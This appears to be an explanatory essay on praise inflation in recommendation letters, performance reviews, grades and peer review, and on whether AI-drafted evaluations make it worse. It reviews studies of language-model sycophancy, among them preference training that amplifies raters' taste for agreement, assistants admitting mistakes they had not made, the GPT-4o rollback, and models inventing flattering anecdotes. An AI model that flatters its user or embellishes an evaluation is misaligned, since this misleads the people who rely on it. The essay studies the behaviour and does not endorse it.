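# Praise inflation when AI drafts evaluations of people

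## What evaluations of people are for and what it means to inflate them

Praise inflation is the tendency of written judgements about people to be more favourable than the facts warrant. Professors, managers and admissions officers were complaining about it long before AI was involved. It now concerns AI because people draft many of these judgements with language models (AI systems that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). A professor might paste in a student's CV and ask for a recommendation letter, or a manager might paste in a page of notes and ask for an annual review. If the draft is kinder than the professor or manager would have been, and they send it unchanged, it may mislead whoever relies on it.

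An evaluation is a written judgement of a person, or of a person's work, that somebody else reads in order to decide something about that person. The subject is the person being judged, the signer is the person who puts their name to the evaluation, and the reader is the person who makes the decision. The signer doesn't have to write the text, and a model can do much of the writing. An evaluation is fully AI-written if a model produces both the judgement and the text, and AI-assisted if a person uses a model for some part of the work and signs the result. A manager who decides that an employee had a mediocre year, and then asks a model to put this tactfully, can notice if the draft describes a good year instead, but a manager who let the model decide has no judgement of their own to compare the draft with.

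### Who signs, who reads and what they decide

Teachers, colleagues and former employers sign recommendation letters, and committees read them. *Evaluation and the Academy* (Rosovsky and Hartley, 2002), a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, names promotion, tenure, grants, fellowships, graduate admission and jobs as the usual occasions. In some fields a letter is almost required. *An Evaluation of Non-Uniform Grade Distribution* (Gowman, Dazzo and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 survey in which 80% of the doctors who run emergency-medicine residencies, the hospital posts where new physicians train, wanted at least one standardized letter before offering an applicant an interview.

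An employee's supervisor signs the performance review, which usually combines a rating on a short scale with some paragraphs of text. In the US civil service, supervisors remain responsible by rule for assessing performance and documenting the results, as Kupor (2026) reminded federal agencies in *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*. (Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management, or OPM, which sets personnel rules for the federal government.) More senior managers and personnel staff read the reviews, which affect promotions, awards, discipline and retention, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*.

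Comments on student work are an unusual kind of evaluation because the student being evaluated reads them first. The student uses them to decide what to revise, how hard to work, and whether to continue in the discipline. The grade, unlike the comments, also reaches graduate schools and employers. In *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College*, Claybaugh (2025), Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, expects grades to motivate students, inform them about what they have mastered, and distinguish the strongest work for prizes and admissions. A kind comment can motivate students without showing them what they have mastered or distinguishing the strongest work.

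Peer review belongs on the list because judgements of papers affect researchers' careers. Researchers review manuscripts for journals and conferences, usually anonymously, so "signer" here means the person who answers to the editor for the review. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, gathered 532 policies on promotion to full professor from universities and government agencies in 121 countries, and weighted them by the number of researchers in each country. Research outputs figure in 97% of the policies. About 61% count publications, whereas only about 28% call for a judgement of the publications' quality that does not rest on metrics. Many promotion committees therefore count papers that peer reviewers have already judged, and an overgenerous review can affect a later decision about a person by adding to that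 count.

### Inflation before AI

American reference writers were once blunt. In *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, an essay for the American Association of University Professors, the historian Peter Stearns quotes a 1930s letter about a teacher: "His pupils are fairly well interested in their work, but never excel." By 1966, when the psychologist George Siskind reviewed references for medical interns, 87% of the references were resoundingly positive and only 6% contained specific criticism. In 1988, two other psychologists asked where the other 90% of interns were, since the letters they saw ranked every intern in the top 10%.

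A form with tick-boxes does not fix this by itself. Gowman and colleagues examined 270 standardized letters that doctors outside emergency medicine wrote for applicants to one residency programme in 2020–21, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The form asks writers to compare the student with all the students they have worked with over the past few years. Writers placed the student in the top 10% in 61.9% of the letters, and in the top third in 95%. In an earlier study of the same kind of letter from emergency physicians, who had guidance and training in how to use it, the shares were 18% and 55%. Some of the difference may not be flattery. Students chose who wrote the letters from outside emergency medicine, presumably people who thought well of them, and the pandemic may have made the writers more lenient. Still, one programme's applicants were probably not as strong a group as these ratings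 suggest.

Workplace ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression* (Golman and Bhatia, 2012) cites a 1992 review that found 60 to 70% of employees in the top two categories of five-point scales. OPM's *Performance Appraisal for General Schedule, Prevailing Rate, and Certain Other Employees* (2026) reports similar figures for the US government. In fiscal year 2013, about 61% of permanent staff below the senior executive grades had one of the two highest ratings, and 99% were at least "fully successful". For 2022 to 2024, among staff on a five-level scale, 64.4% had one of the two highest ratings and 0.5% fell below "fully successful". The two groups differ slightly, so the small rise means little, but the 2013 figures show that ratings were already generous a decade before any supervisor could ask a chatbot for a draft.

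University grades have climbed more steeply. A grades made up 24% of all grades at Harvard College in 2005, 40.3% in 2015 and 60.2% in 2025. Claybaugh dates the fastest growth to the late 2010s, followed by a further spike in the year of remote teaching and then a flattening. By this account, most of the rise again came before ChatGPT. Rosovsky and Hartley report a survey of American undergraduates in which grades of A-minus or better rose from 7% in the late 1960s to 26% in 1993. Average scores on the SAT, the main college entrance test, fell by 5% over the same period.

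People who sign recommendation letters have several reasons to inflate them. A professor wants the student to get the place, and a department looks good when its students do. A colleague who has just been denied tenure needs a job elsewhere. Letters also leak, and referees have reported harassment from candidates who saw what they wrote. Rosovsky and Hartley give most weight to fear of legal action, which they say separates letters from grades. They trace this fear to a 1974 law that gave American students access to their files, but admit that such lawsuits are rare. Stearns argues in the AAUP essay that letters had already become effusive in the 1960s, before there was any law or litigation to fear. He blames fiercer competition for college places and teachers who had come to see themselves more as mentors than as judges. Stearns has the better case on the dates, though fear of lawsuits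 may still have helped sustain the inflation.

Managers have a simpler motive. *(Not) Managing Performance* (Kupor, 2025) describes a policy at OPM itself that denied annual bonuses to employees rated 3 out of 5. Managers did not want to cost their own people money, so they gave out 4s and 5s.

Stearns agrees with Rosovsky and Hartley about what keeps inflation going, whatever started it. Once most referees write in superlatives, readers take a measured letter as a warning, so a candid referee harms the student without improving the system. One faculty member compared this to a nuclear arms race, in which UCLA had better use lots of adjectives if Michigan does. Rosovsky and Hartley therefore don't attribute inflation to a lack of courage in individual instructors, who they say have very little choice.

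### Level inflation and compression

"Inflation" covers several different faults, and evidence of one is often not evidence of another.

Level inflation means that evaluations are on average more favourable than a stated benchmark, and the benchmark is hard to choose. Rosovsky and Hartley define grade inflation as a rise in average grades over time without a corresponding rise in achievement, so their benchmark is an earlier cohort plus some independent measure such as test scores. Claybaugh uses the wording of the scale itself. Harvard's guidelines reserve an A for work of "exceptional quality", and it is difficult to believe that 60% of the work meets that description. Another possible benchmark is a second opinion on the same people from raters who know them well and have nothing to gain.

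A high average does not by itself show that ratings are inflated. OPM argues that a working system would not give close to half of all federal employees the top rating. That is plausible, but it assumes that ratings should separate employees from one another. If they measure each employee against the requirements of the job, a well-chosen workforce could honestly score high. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union, relied on something like this argument when it objected to OPM's plan to limit the share of top ratings. FedManager reports the union's complaint that staff would be "rated not based on their ability, knowledge and skill" but against each other. The dispute is partly about which benchmark to use, and more data on ratings will not settle that.

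Compression means that evaluations of strong and weak subjects differ less than the subjects themselves do. Compressed ratings can still have exactly the right average. A single letter is not enough to detect compression, which takes a group of subjects whose real differences are known from another source, or at least a second set of ratings of the same people on a scale with more room to show differences.

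Researchers who study appraisal use the term "leniency bias" for a rater's tendency to use the top of a scale more than the bottom, and "centrality bias" for the tendency to crowd ratings around the middle. Golman and Bhatia show that even a manager who sincerely wants to be accurate will display both biases if they see performance imperfectly and feel worse about rating someone too low than too high.

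In their worked example, competence in a workforce averages 50, with a standard deviation of 8. The manager observes each employee's performance, which reflects competence plus luck, and the luck has a standard deviation of 6. One employee, Barry, appears to perform at 60. Some of that is probably good luck, and the correct statistical adjustment keeps 64% of the distance from the average, so the best estimate of Barry's competence is 56.4. Bob, who appears to perform at 40, gets a best estimate of 43.6. The centrality is that these estimates are closer together than the performances were. If the manager also finds it six times worse to underrate than to overrate, the ideal rating leaves only a one-in-seven chance that the employee's true competence is higher. This adds 5.1 points to everybody's rating. Barry ends up with about 61.5, higher than the performance the manager saw, and Bob with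 48.7. Across the whole workforce, ratings average 55.1 with a standard deviation of 6.4, compared with 50 and 8 for competence.

In this model, managers who know less give more generous ratings, and those ratings differ less from one another. Both effects are relevant to AI drafts, because an AI given only a CV and two lines of instruction has very little information about the person.

### Five candidates

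The two faults also do different damage. Suppose one signer evaluates five candidates whose true quality ranges from 1 to 5. In the first case, the signer adds two points to everyone's score, on a scale that goes high enough. In the second, the signer gives everyone a 4 or a 5.

| Candidate | True quality | Two points added | Everyone a 4 or a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Lena | 2 | 4 | 4 |
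| Ivo | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Ruth | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Tess | 5 | 7 | 5 |

Adding two points to every score is pure level inflation. A reader who knows the signer's habit can subtract two and recover the true scores exactly. A reader who doesn't know the habit will still choose Tess over Ruth and Ruth over Ivo, and will go wrong only when comparing these candidates with something outside the group, such as a fixed pass mark of 4, which Lena now clears, or a candidate evaluated by a stricter signer.

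With everyone on a 4 or a 5, the average is 4.4, compared with 5 in the version with two points added, so there is less inflation by the usual measure, but the reader is much worse off. Five candidates can be ranked in 120 ways. Their true qualities fit only one of those rankings, but the compressed ratings fit twelve. A reader with one place to fill has to choose between Ruth and Tess at random, and can't tell Omar from Ivo, who is two full points better. Knowing the signer's habits doesn't help, because the ratings no longer contain the differences. Even this assumes that the better candidates still get the 5s. If the choice between a 4 and a 5 depends on the signer's mood or on how politely a candidate asked, the ratings are even less useful.

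Because real scales have a maximum, raising everyone's rating can erase the differences among the best candidates. Rosovsky and Hartley point out that prices can rise without limit, but no grade can go higher than an A. Adding two points to each of the five candidates' ratings would be harmless on a scale with no maximum. On a scale that stops at 5, the ratings become 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the three best candidates can no longer be told apart. At Harvard, the median grade average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in fifteen years, on a scale that ends at 4.0, according to Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. The cutoff for the highest honours in 2025 was 3.989, which means the college has to separate its best students by thousandths of a point.

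Inflation can also be uneven, which hurts readers even when the scale has plenty of room. If Omar and Lena have a generous referee who adds two points while the other three have a strict one, Omar draws level with Ivo and Lena with Ruth. Penn State's *The Paradox of Praise*, a guide for letter writers, relays a philosopher's complaint that inflated praise haphazardly injures those who do not get it, because two equal candidates are rated differently depending on how much their referees flatter. The same pattern could arise when some signers use a model and others do not, if the model's drafts are more generous.

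### Embellishment, and warm text beside a cool score

Most evaluations contain text as well as ratings, and letters often have no ratings. Embellishment, which affects only the text, is praise or facts that the signer did not supply and the record does not support. Examples are calling someone a "natural leader" when the notes don't mention leadership, or citing an award that nobody gave. The record is the CV, the transcript, the manager's notes or the essay under discussion. A checker can find embellishment in a single document by comparing it with the record, without knowing how good the subject is. Embellishment can also occur without level inflation, as when a letter includes an invented anecdote about a student who deserves the praise.

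The text of an evaluation can also be warmer than the verdict it accompanies. Peer review is a good place to look for this because reviewers at many conferences both score a paper and comment on it, and the decision is public, so the comments can be checked against the score and the decision. Wen (2026), in *Decoupling Scores and Text*, gathered more than 30,000 submissions from 2021 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, and tried to predict from the reviews which papers the conference had accepted.

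The scores predicted the decisions better than the text did. A rule that accepts any paper with an average score above 5.8 out of 10 was right 90.65% of the time, and the best statistical model reached 91%. The best result from the text alone was 81%, by a language model that read only the section on weaknesses. Always guessing "reject" would have been right for about 68% of the 2025 papers, so the text improved on that guess by roughly 13 points and the scores by 23.

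It is less clear how much of this gap comes from the text itself. The 91% came from a model trained on past decisions, and the 81% from a language model without that training. The difference shrank when the same language model was tested on scores and text separately. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84% from scores and 81% from text, while GPT-5 reached 86% from scores and at best 78% from text. One weaker model did slightly better from text. The gap was wider than ten points among programs trained on past reviews, but those programs process text crudely. The verdict therefore seems harder to infer from the comments than from the scores, by an amount that depends on the model used.

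Wen attributes this to politeness. Wen counted positive and negative words and found that positive comments made up more than 60% of the total on nearly every aspect of a paper, whether or not the conference accepted it. The most confusing cases were rejected papers with an average score near the borderline (5.63), where most reviewers were favourable and one gave a very low score. The tone of their reviews was closer to that of clearly accepted papers than to that of clearly rejected ones. Word counts are a rough measure, and reviewers who must fill in a section on strengths will write some positive words whatever they think. The later years may also include reviews that a model helped to write, which Wen did not separate out. Still, the basic finding matches the experience of researchers who have received compliments along with a rejection.

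Warm wording in a paper review does little harm, because the conference chair can correct for it with the score. An admissions officer reading a narrative letter has no score and must infer the referee's rating from the adjectives alone. Any warmth a model adds is therefore likely to matter most in letters and in comments to students who see no grade.

### The argument

The worry about AI-drafted evaluations comes down to an argument with three premises.

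1. A model asked to evaluate someone is more generous than a careful human would be.
2. The generosity survives the signer, who passes the draft on without bringing it back to what they actually think.
3. Readers cannot undo it.

An evaluation should therefore change the reader's estimate of the person less than it used to.

The first premise compares models with a "careful human." Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell its user what the user seems to want to hear, is an obvious possible cause of inflated praise, but the premise could be true or false whatever the cause. The human referees who put 95% of their students in the top third were not obviously careful. A model might be more generous than a careful evaluator but no more generous than the usual one, in which case having it draft evaluations would leave the average about where it was.

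The second premise almost always holds for evaluations written entirely by AI, because nobody has formed a separate judgement that could temper the draft. It may not hold for AI-assisted evaluations, because a signer who knows the person being evaluated can remove the superlatives. But that signer still has all the old reasons to leave them in, and no longer has to write them.

Whether the third premise holds depends on what kind of inflation the model produces. Readers can undo a uniform and well-known shift, as with the two points added to the five candidates. They cannot undo compression, however well they know the signer. They can undo an uneven shift only if they can tell which drafts came from a model. They can detect some embellishment, since a committee can check an invented award against a CV, but it can hardly check an invented anecdote about perseverance.

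Even if all three premises are true, the size of the loss depends on how informative the evaluations were to begin with. Rosovsky and Hartley believed in 2002 that employers and graduate schools were already using tests and interviews to work around inflated grades, and they expected uninformative letters to push readers towards phoning friends. Inflation would do more damage where people still write candidly and readers still believe them, because an evaluation that nobody trusts has little value left to lose.

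AI drafting could inflate letters of recommendation and still make them more informative. Human referees vary widely in how generous they are, and a reader who sees only one letter from each can't tell the generous referees from the strict ones. If one model drafted all the letters, inflated everyone's praise by the same known amount, and preserved the differences between candidates, readers would have one bias to correct for instead of hundreds. The referees would also have to sign the letters without adding their own adjustments.

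## Why a language model might praise too much

A professor who asks a model for a recommendation letter may get an overgenerous draft for at least four reasons. The model's developer may have trained it on the choices of people who liked agreeable answers. The letters and reviews in its training text may already have been too kind. The professor asked for a recommendation, which is meant to argue for somebody. And if the professor supplies only a name and a course title, the model has little to write except general compliments. All four causes could affect the same draft, but they differ in who gets flattered and what would stop it.

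### From a slight preference to a habit

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. They then train it on example requests with good responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Most developers then adjust the model towards the answers that people prefer, classically through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

RLHF begins with pairs of answers. A rater reads a request and two possible answers, a and b, and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The scores should reproduce the raters' choices through this formula:

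P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), converts the difference between two answers' scores, t, into the probability that the first answer wins. Answers with equal scores should each win half the time. An answer one point ahead should win about 73% of the time, and an answer two points ahead about 88%. Raters don't give reasons for their choices, so the reward model adds points for whatever features are more common in winning answers. If raters lean towards kind answers, it adds points for kindness as well as for accuracy.

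Suppose raters compare a warm letter with a measured one and pick the warm one 55% of the time. The formula gives 55% when the warm letter scores about 0.2 points higher. The developer then trains the chat model to write high-scoring answers, while penalizing it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the ideal outcome of this training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The new probability of each answer is the old one multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the model used to write warm and measured letters equally often, then with β at 1 it writes warm ones 55% of the time, matching the raters. The share rises to 73% with β at 5, 88% at 10 and 98% at 20, so a slight preference among raters can produce a model that hardly ever writes a measured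 letter.

This example assumes that all warm letters earn the same score. Scores actually vary, and a few pairs in which the flattering answer scores much lower can outweigh many in which it scores slightly higher. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested some public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the responses that went along had the higher average score. When the researchers generated several new responses to one of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, it became more sycophantic as the number of responses grew, whereas on the other questions it became more truthful.

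Preference training can make a model more or less flattering. Raters can't look up whether a student is unusually perceptive, as they could the answer to a trivia question. Training may therefore make recommendation letters more flattering, although Shapira and colleagues did not test any.

Actual raters do seem to slightly prefer agreeable answers. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded more than 40,000 examples from three sets of human choices. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons in two of the sets and 52% in the third, so the 55% above is realistic. But much of this agreement was deserved, because the user was often right. The clearest exception came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on pairs of answers. When users there made invalid claims about moral or personal matters,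 the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. In a dataset built to study the values of annotators from five countries, the margin was slightly negative. How much raters favor agreement depends a good deal on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

The raters can also be AI models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model on the verdicts of an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judge's instructions played these values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

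### What researchers have measured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave the first systematic account of sycophancy in AI assistants in public use. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In the test closest to evaluation, they asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, once without giving an opinion and again with an added sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants gave warmer feedback on the same text when users said they liked it or had written it, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked it.

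The assistants also deferred to users on factual questions. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked whether it was sure. Sharma and colleagues looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data. Agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer raters chose, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers. Sycophantic feedback increased during Claude 2's training, but the model was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

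A much more public example is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Besides increasing flattery, the update had the effect of "fueling anger" and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This explanation fits the account of preference training above, but it comes from the company that made the mistake, not from a controlled experiment.

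Advice about personal problems rarely has a right answer, so *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people who had answered the same questions, counting how often a response protected the user's self-image. Eight models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, against 22% for the human advisers, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90%, against 60%. A larger study in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models took the user's side in 51% of cases where a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

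The human answers are an imperfect benchmark. Many came from top-voted Reddit comments, and Reddit voters may favor blunt verdicts. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds that models and people also disagree about moral questions for reasons other than sycophancy, which may explain some of the gap.

There is little evidence of steady improvement since then. *FIGS* (2026), a test using longer conversations, covers eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and finds them often sycophantic and rarely cold. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini, whose average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 to 1.83 and then fell to 1.48. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy. More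 hopefully, Wang (2026) found in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* that DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, was less likely to side with whoever told the story. These studies use different scales, so they can't show whether the best model of 2026 is better than the best of 2023.

Researchers also disagree about whether companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted and preferred the sycophantic model. Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants found an extra-sycophantic model less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results are compatible, because Cheng and colleagues compared a typical amount of sycophancy with very little, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a typical amount with a great deal. Users may prefer roughly the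 amount of sycophancy they already get.

### Training text, requests and missing facts

Preference training may matter less than its critics suppose. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. On a benchmark of social sycophancy, the average score rose from 47% after next-word training to 78% after supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The developers used methods that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and large commercial models may behave differently. The two explanations can also overlap, because a new model can inherit the habits of an older, preference-trained model if its developer uses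 the older model's responses as examples.

A language model learns to write letters and reviews from existing ones, which were inflated long before ChatGPT. It will therefore follow "I am writing to recommend" with superlatives, even if it has no tendency to please its user. Imitation alone should make it only about as generous as the usual referee, but it could overshoot if the examples are unrepresentative. Real letters are mostly confidential, so the training text probably contains a disproportionate number of samples and templates, and people who write a sample letter tend to invent an excellent candidate. A model also does not necessarily pick up the motives behind human inflation. One model did not raise its ratings when its instructions mentioned that a bonus depended on them.

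Research on the general tone of AI text gives this explanation only modest support. *CLEAR* (2025) cites several studies in which model-written text was more positive than human writing. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) found the same in conversations, although one reasoning model, o3, matched the human tone in one of the two comparisons. But the survey *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025) reports that studies disagree about whether AI text contains more positive sentiment, and agree mainly that it contains more neutral text. A cheerful tone in conversation is also very different from an inflated judgement of a person, so a direct comparison of model-written and human-written letters would be better evidence than any of these papers.

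A simpler explanation is the request itself. Someone who asks for a recommendation is asking for advocacy, so a model that supplies it is doing what was asked. Workplace requests can also favor praise. *The Stability Trap* (2026) prints a prompt that casts the model as a personnel specialist helping a manager write a review. The prompt calls for a "clear and balanced summary", but it also calls for a summary of the employee's strengths "to inspire continued high performance", and its heading for weaknesses is "areas for growth". A manager who used this prompt could get a flattering review without wanting one.

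If wording is the cause, changing it should help. In *FIGS*, an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight models. It also made their responses colder in conversations that called for sympathy, so a manager who tries it should check that the review hasn't become unfairly harsh.

A language model may also praise too much when it has little information about the candidate. A letter is expected to fill a page, so a model given two lines of notes is likely to add general compliments that suit almost anyone, such as "a pleasure to work with". Ratings should then rise and bunch together, as they do in Golman and Bhatia's model of the poorly informed manager, though here the cause is the conventions of the genre rather than a fear of underrating someone. Scarce information can also lead a language model to embellish, because an invented anecdote fills space even better than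 an adjective does.

*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), an early study of reference letters written by ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, used two kinds of request. One gave the model only a simple description of the candidate, and the other also included personal details and experience. The study looked for gender bias, including in the invented content, but the same comparison could show how much of the praise comes from a lack of facts.

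### Pleasing the signer or flattering the subject

When people ask a model about their own poems, the user is also the person being judged, so the model pleases the user by flattering them. When a model drafts an evaluation, the user signs it and the person being judged is usually absent. A model that pleases its user would therefore be expected to be kind about that person only when the user is kind about them.

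*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image; the model moves towards it; and the answer becomes less truthful or less independent as a result. By this definition, a model that overpraises a student when nothing in the request hints at the signer's opinion is being lenient, not sycophantic. The two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a professor who asks for a recommendation letter has already hinted at a favourable opinion.

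When a referee likes a student with a mediocre record and asks a model to draft the letter, sycophancy and leniency both produce too much praise, and the letter alone can't show which one is responsible. *Beacon* (2025), a test of sycophancy, includes a similar workplace example. A manager wants to go easy on an employee who is getting divorced, and the sycophantic answer recommends a positive review. A model could give that answer because the manager wants it or because the model is generous about everyone.

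The dismissal case helps distinguish sycophancy from leniency, because sycophancy should make the draft harsher than the record warrants, while leniency should make it kinder than the manager wants. Existing evidence suggests that models are harsher when their users are. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants criticized a text more when the user disliked it. In a version of the Reddit test that presents the same quarrel from each side, models told both parties they were in the right in 48% of cases, each time siding against the person who was absent. An employee is absent in the same way when a manager describes a dispute to a chatbot. In the preprint of the *Science* study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

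Stored information about the person signing the evaluation could add to this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. *The Memory Trap* (2026) had models judge mathematical work after giving them notes from earlier conversations in which users had asked for either kindness or rigour. It concludes that memory can cause both sycophancy and excessive criticism. A manager who has complained to an assistant about lax standards might therefore get a harsh review of someone who has done nothing wrong.

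The neutral committee offers no opinion for the model to agree with, so any excess praise must come from something else. The closest evidence comes from models that assign scores, and it is mixed. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that AI scorers in clinical settings have given higher marks than human evaluators. For essays, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites studies in which models gave lower marks than humans and penalized small errors that humans discounted. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites others in which models clustered their scores around the middle. This centrality bias could produce compression without raising the average. Some models are also more generous than others, and in *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) the higher-ranked ones gave lower scores. These findings show little sign of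 universal leniency, though a model could score strictly and still write effusive prose.

Preference training could also make a model too kind to the employee whom the manager wants to dismiss. Raters may have rewarded agreement with the user, which is what most sycophancy research measures, but they may also have rewarded pleasant prose, whoever it was about. The table shows these two possibilities separately for three cases: a referee who asks for a recommendation, a manager who asks for an ordinary annual review but makes clear that he wants the employee dismissed, and a committee that asks for a balanced summary without giving an opinion.

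| Cause | Warm referee | Manager seeking dismissal | Neutral committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters rewarded agreement | Too kind | Too harsh | About right |
| Raters rewarded warm prose | Too kind | Too kind | Too kind |
| Training text is kind | As kind as most letters | As kind as most annual reviews | As kind as most summaries |
| Request invites praise | Too kind | About right, if the review form is balanced | About right |
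| Input is thin | Too kind until facts are added | Too kind until facts are added | Too kind until facts are added |

### Experiments that could separate the causes

The simplest experiment would adapt Sharma and colleagues' method. A researcher would give a model the same employee's record many times, sometimes adding that the manager admires the employee, sometimes adding that the manager wants the employee gone, and sometimes adding no opinion. The difference between the model's evaluations in the admiring and hostile versions would measure sycophancy. The difference between its evaluations in the no-opinion version and those of careful, independent raters would measure leniency from all other causes. A study that included only admiring managers could not separate the two.

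A test has to vary the wording of the request separately from the manager's opinion. If a hostile manager asks for "a case for dismissal", either the wording or the opinion could produce a harsh draft. Combinations in which the two conflict are more informative, such as a hostile manager who asks for a recommendation or an admiring manager who asks for a list of problems. If the draft follows the wording, the request is the main cause. If it follows the manager's opinion, the main cause is sycophancy.

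A researcher could test whether thin input causes the inflated praise by raising the number of facts about each subject from two to forty, keeping the same mix of good and bad. If missing information is the problem, praise should fall and embellishment should become rarer. The experiment needs both strong and weak subjects, because the extra facts should also move their evaluations further apart. If everyone's letter is still equally glowing with forty facts in the prompt, thin input can't be the main explanation.

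The effect of the training text is harder to isolate. Comparing genres would help, because a model that imitates human writing should make its letters warmer than its peer reviews by about the same margin as in human writing. A more direct test would repeat Yang and colleagues' comparison of training stages, using letters instead of advice. If a model that has only learned to predict text already completes letters with extravagant praise, that praise cannot have originated with human raters or the developer's example responses. Outside researchers can run this test only on open models, because it requires copies from earlier stages of training. The other tests require only a chatbot, a set of records and some independent judges.

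## Performance reviews

A manager can use a model to write the text of a performance review, choose the rating, or both. Researchers have tested how generously models rate people much more than how generously models write about them, even though some large employers allow AI to write the text but forbid it to choose the rating.

### Drafting the text and choosing the rating

By November 2025, JPMorgan Chase was letting managers write reviews with an internal chatbot. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the bank's guidelines barred managers from using AI to assign performance scores or decide pay and promotions. According to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*, the AI's draft is meant as a "starting point", and employees are responsible for what they submit. Raconteur reports that Citi and IBM also have drafting tools, and that Boston Consulting Group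 says AI drafting cuts review-writing time by up to 40%.

Other products rate employees themselves. Rippling, a payroll company, sells a system that examines a new employee's first 90 days of output, such as code or replies to customers, and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager can agree or disagree with a thumbs up or down. Reworked describes a company where managers used to read a sample of each employee's exchanges with customers, and an AI now scores all of them every day.

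Estimates of AI use in performance reviews vary widely. SHRM, an association for personnel managers, estimates that about 13% of organizations use AI this way, though informal use may be higher, according to Business Report's *How AI can polish performance reviews, or undermine them*. In October 2026, TechRadar's *How would you feel if AI wrote your performance review?* covered a survey of 1,000 managers in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%.

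A June 2025 survey of 1,342 American managers produced much higher figures. Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025) reports that 65% used AI at work, and that 94% of those used it for decisions about their staff. Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that 91% of the managers who used AI to manage people used it to assess performance, which works out to more than half of everyone surveyed. About a fifth said they let AI make decisions without human input. If that is accurate, some employees already receive evaluations written entirely by AI. But these are commercial surveys that asked different questions, and as Axios notes, a manager who "uses AI" might only be organizing data.

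A rule that lets AI draft reviews but not rate employees is hard to follow in practice. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives two examples of what a manager might ask a model to do. One is to go through the year's emails, chats and shared documents and list a team member's "key contributions and achievements". The other is to score the person's communication from 1 to 10. Only the second request breaks a rule like JPMorgan's. But a manager who hasn't yet decided on a rating will read the list of achievements first, and it will contain no failures because the manager didn't ask for any.

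AI could also make reviews more accurate by showing managers more of the work. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate card company Ramp, told reporters that a manager with a few hours to spare might read only 2% of what an employee produced and base the whole review on that. In Golman and Bhatia's model, managers who know less give higher and more similar ratings. A tool that shows them the rest of the work should therefore reduce both problems, provided it includes the bad work as well as the good.

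### Rating chief executives by name

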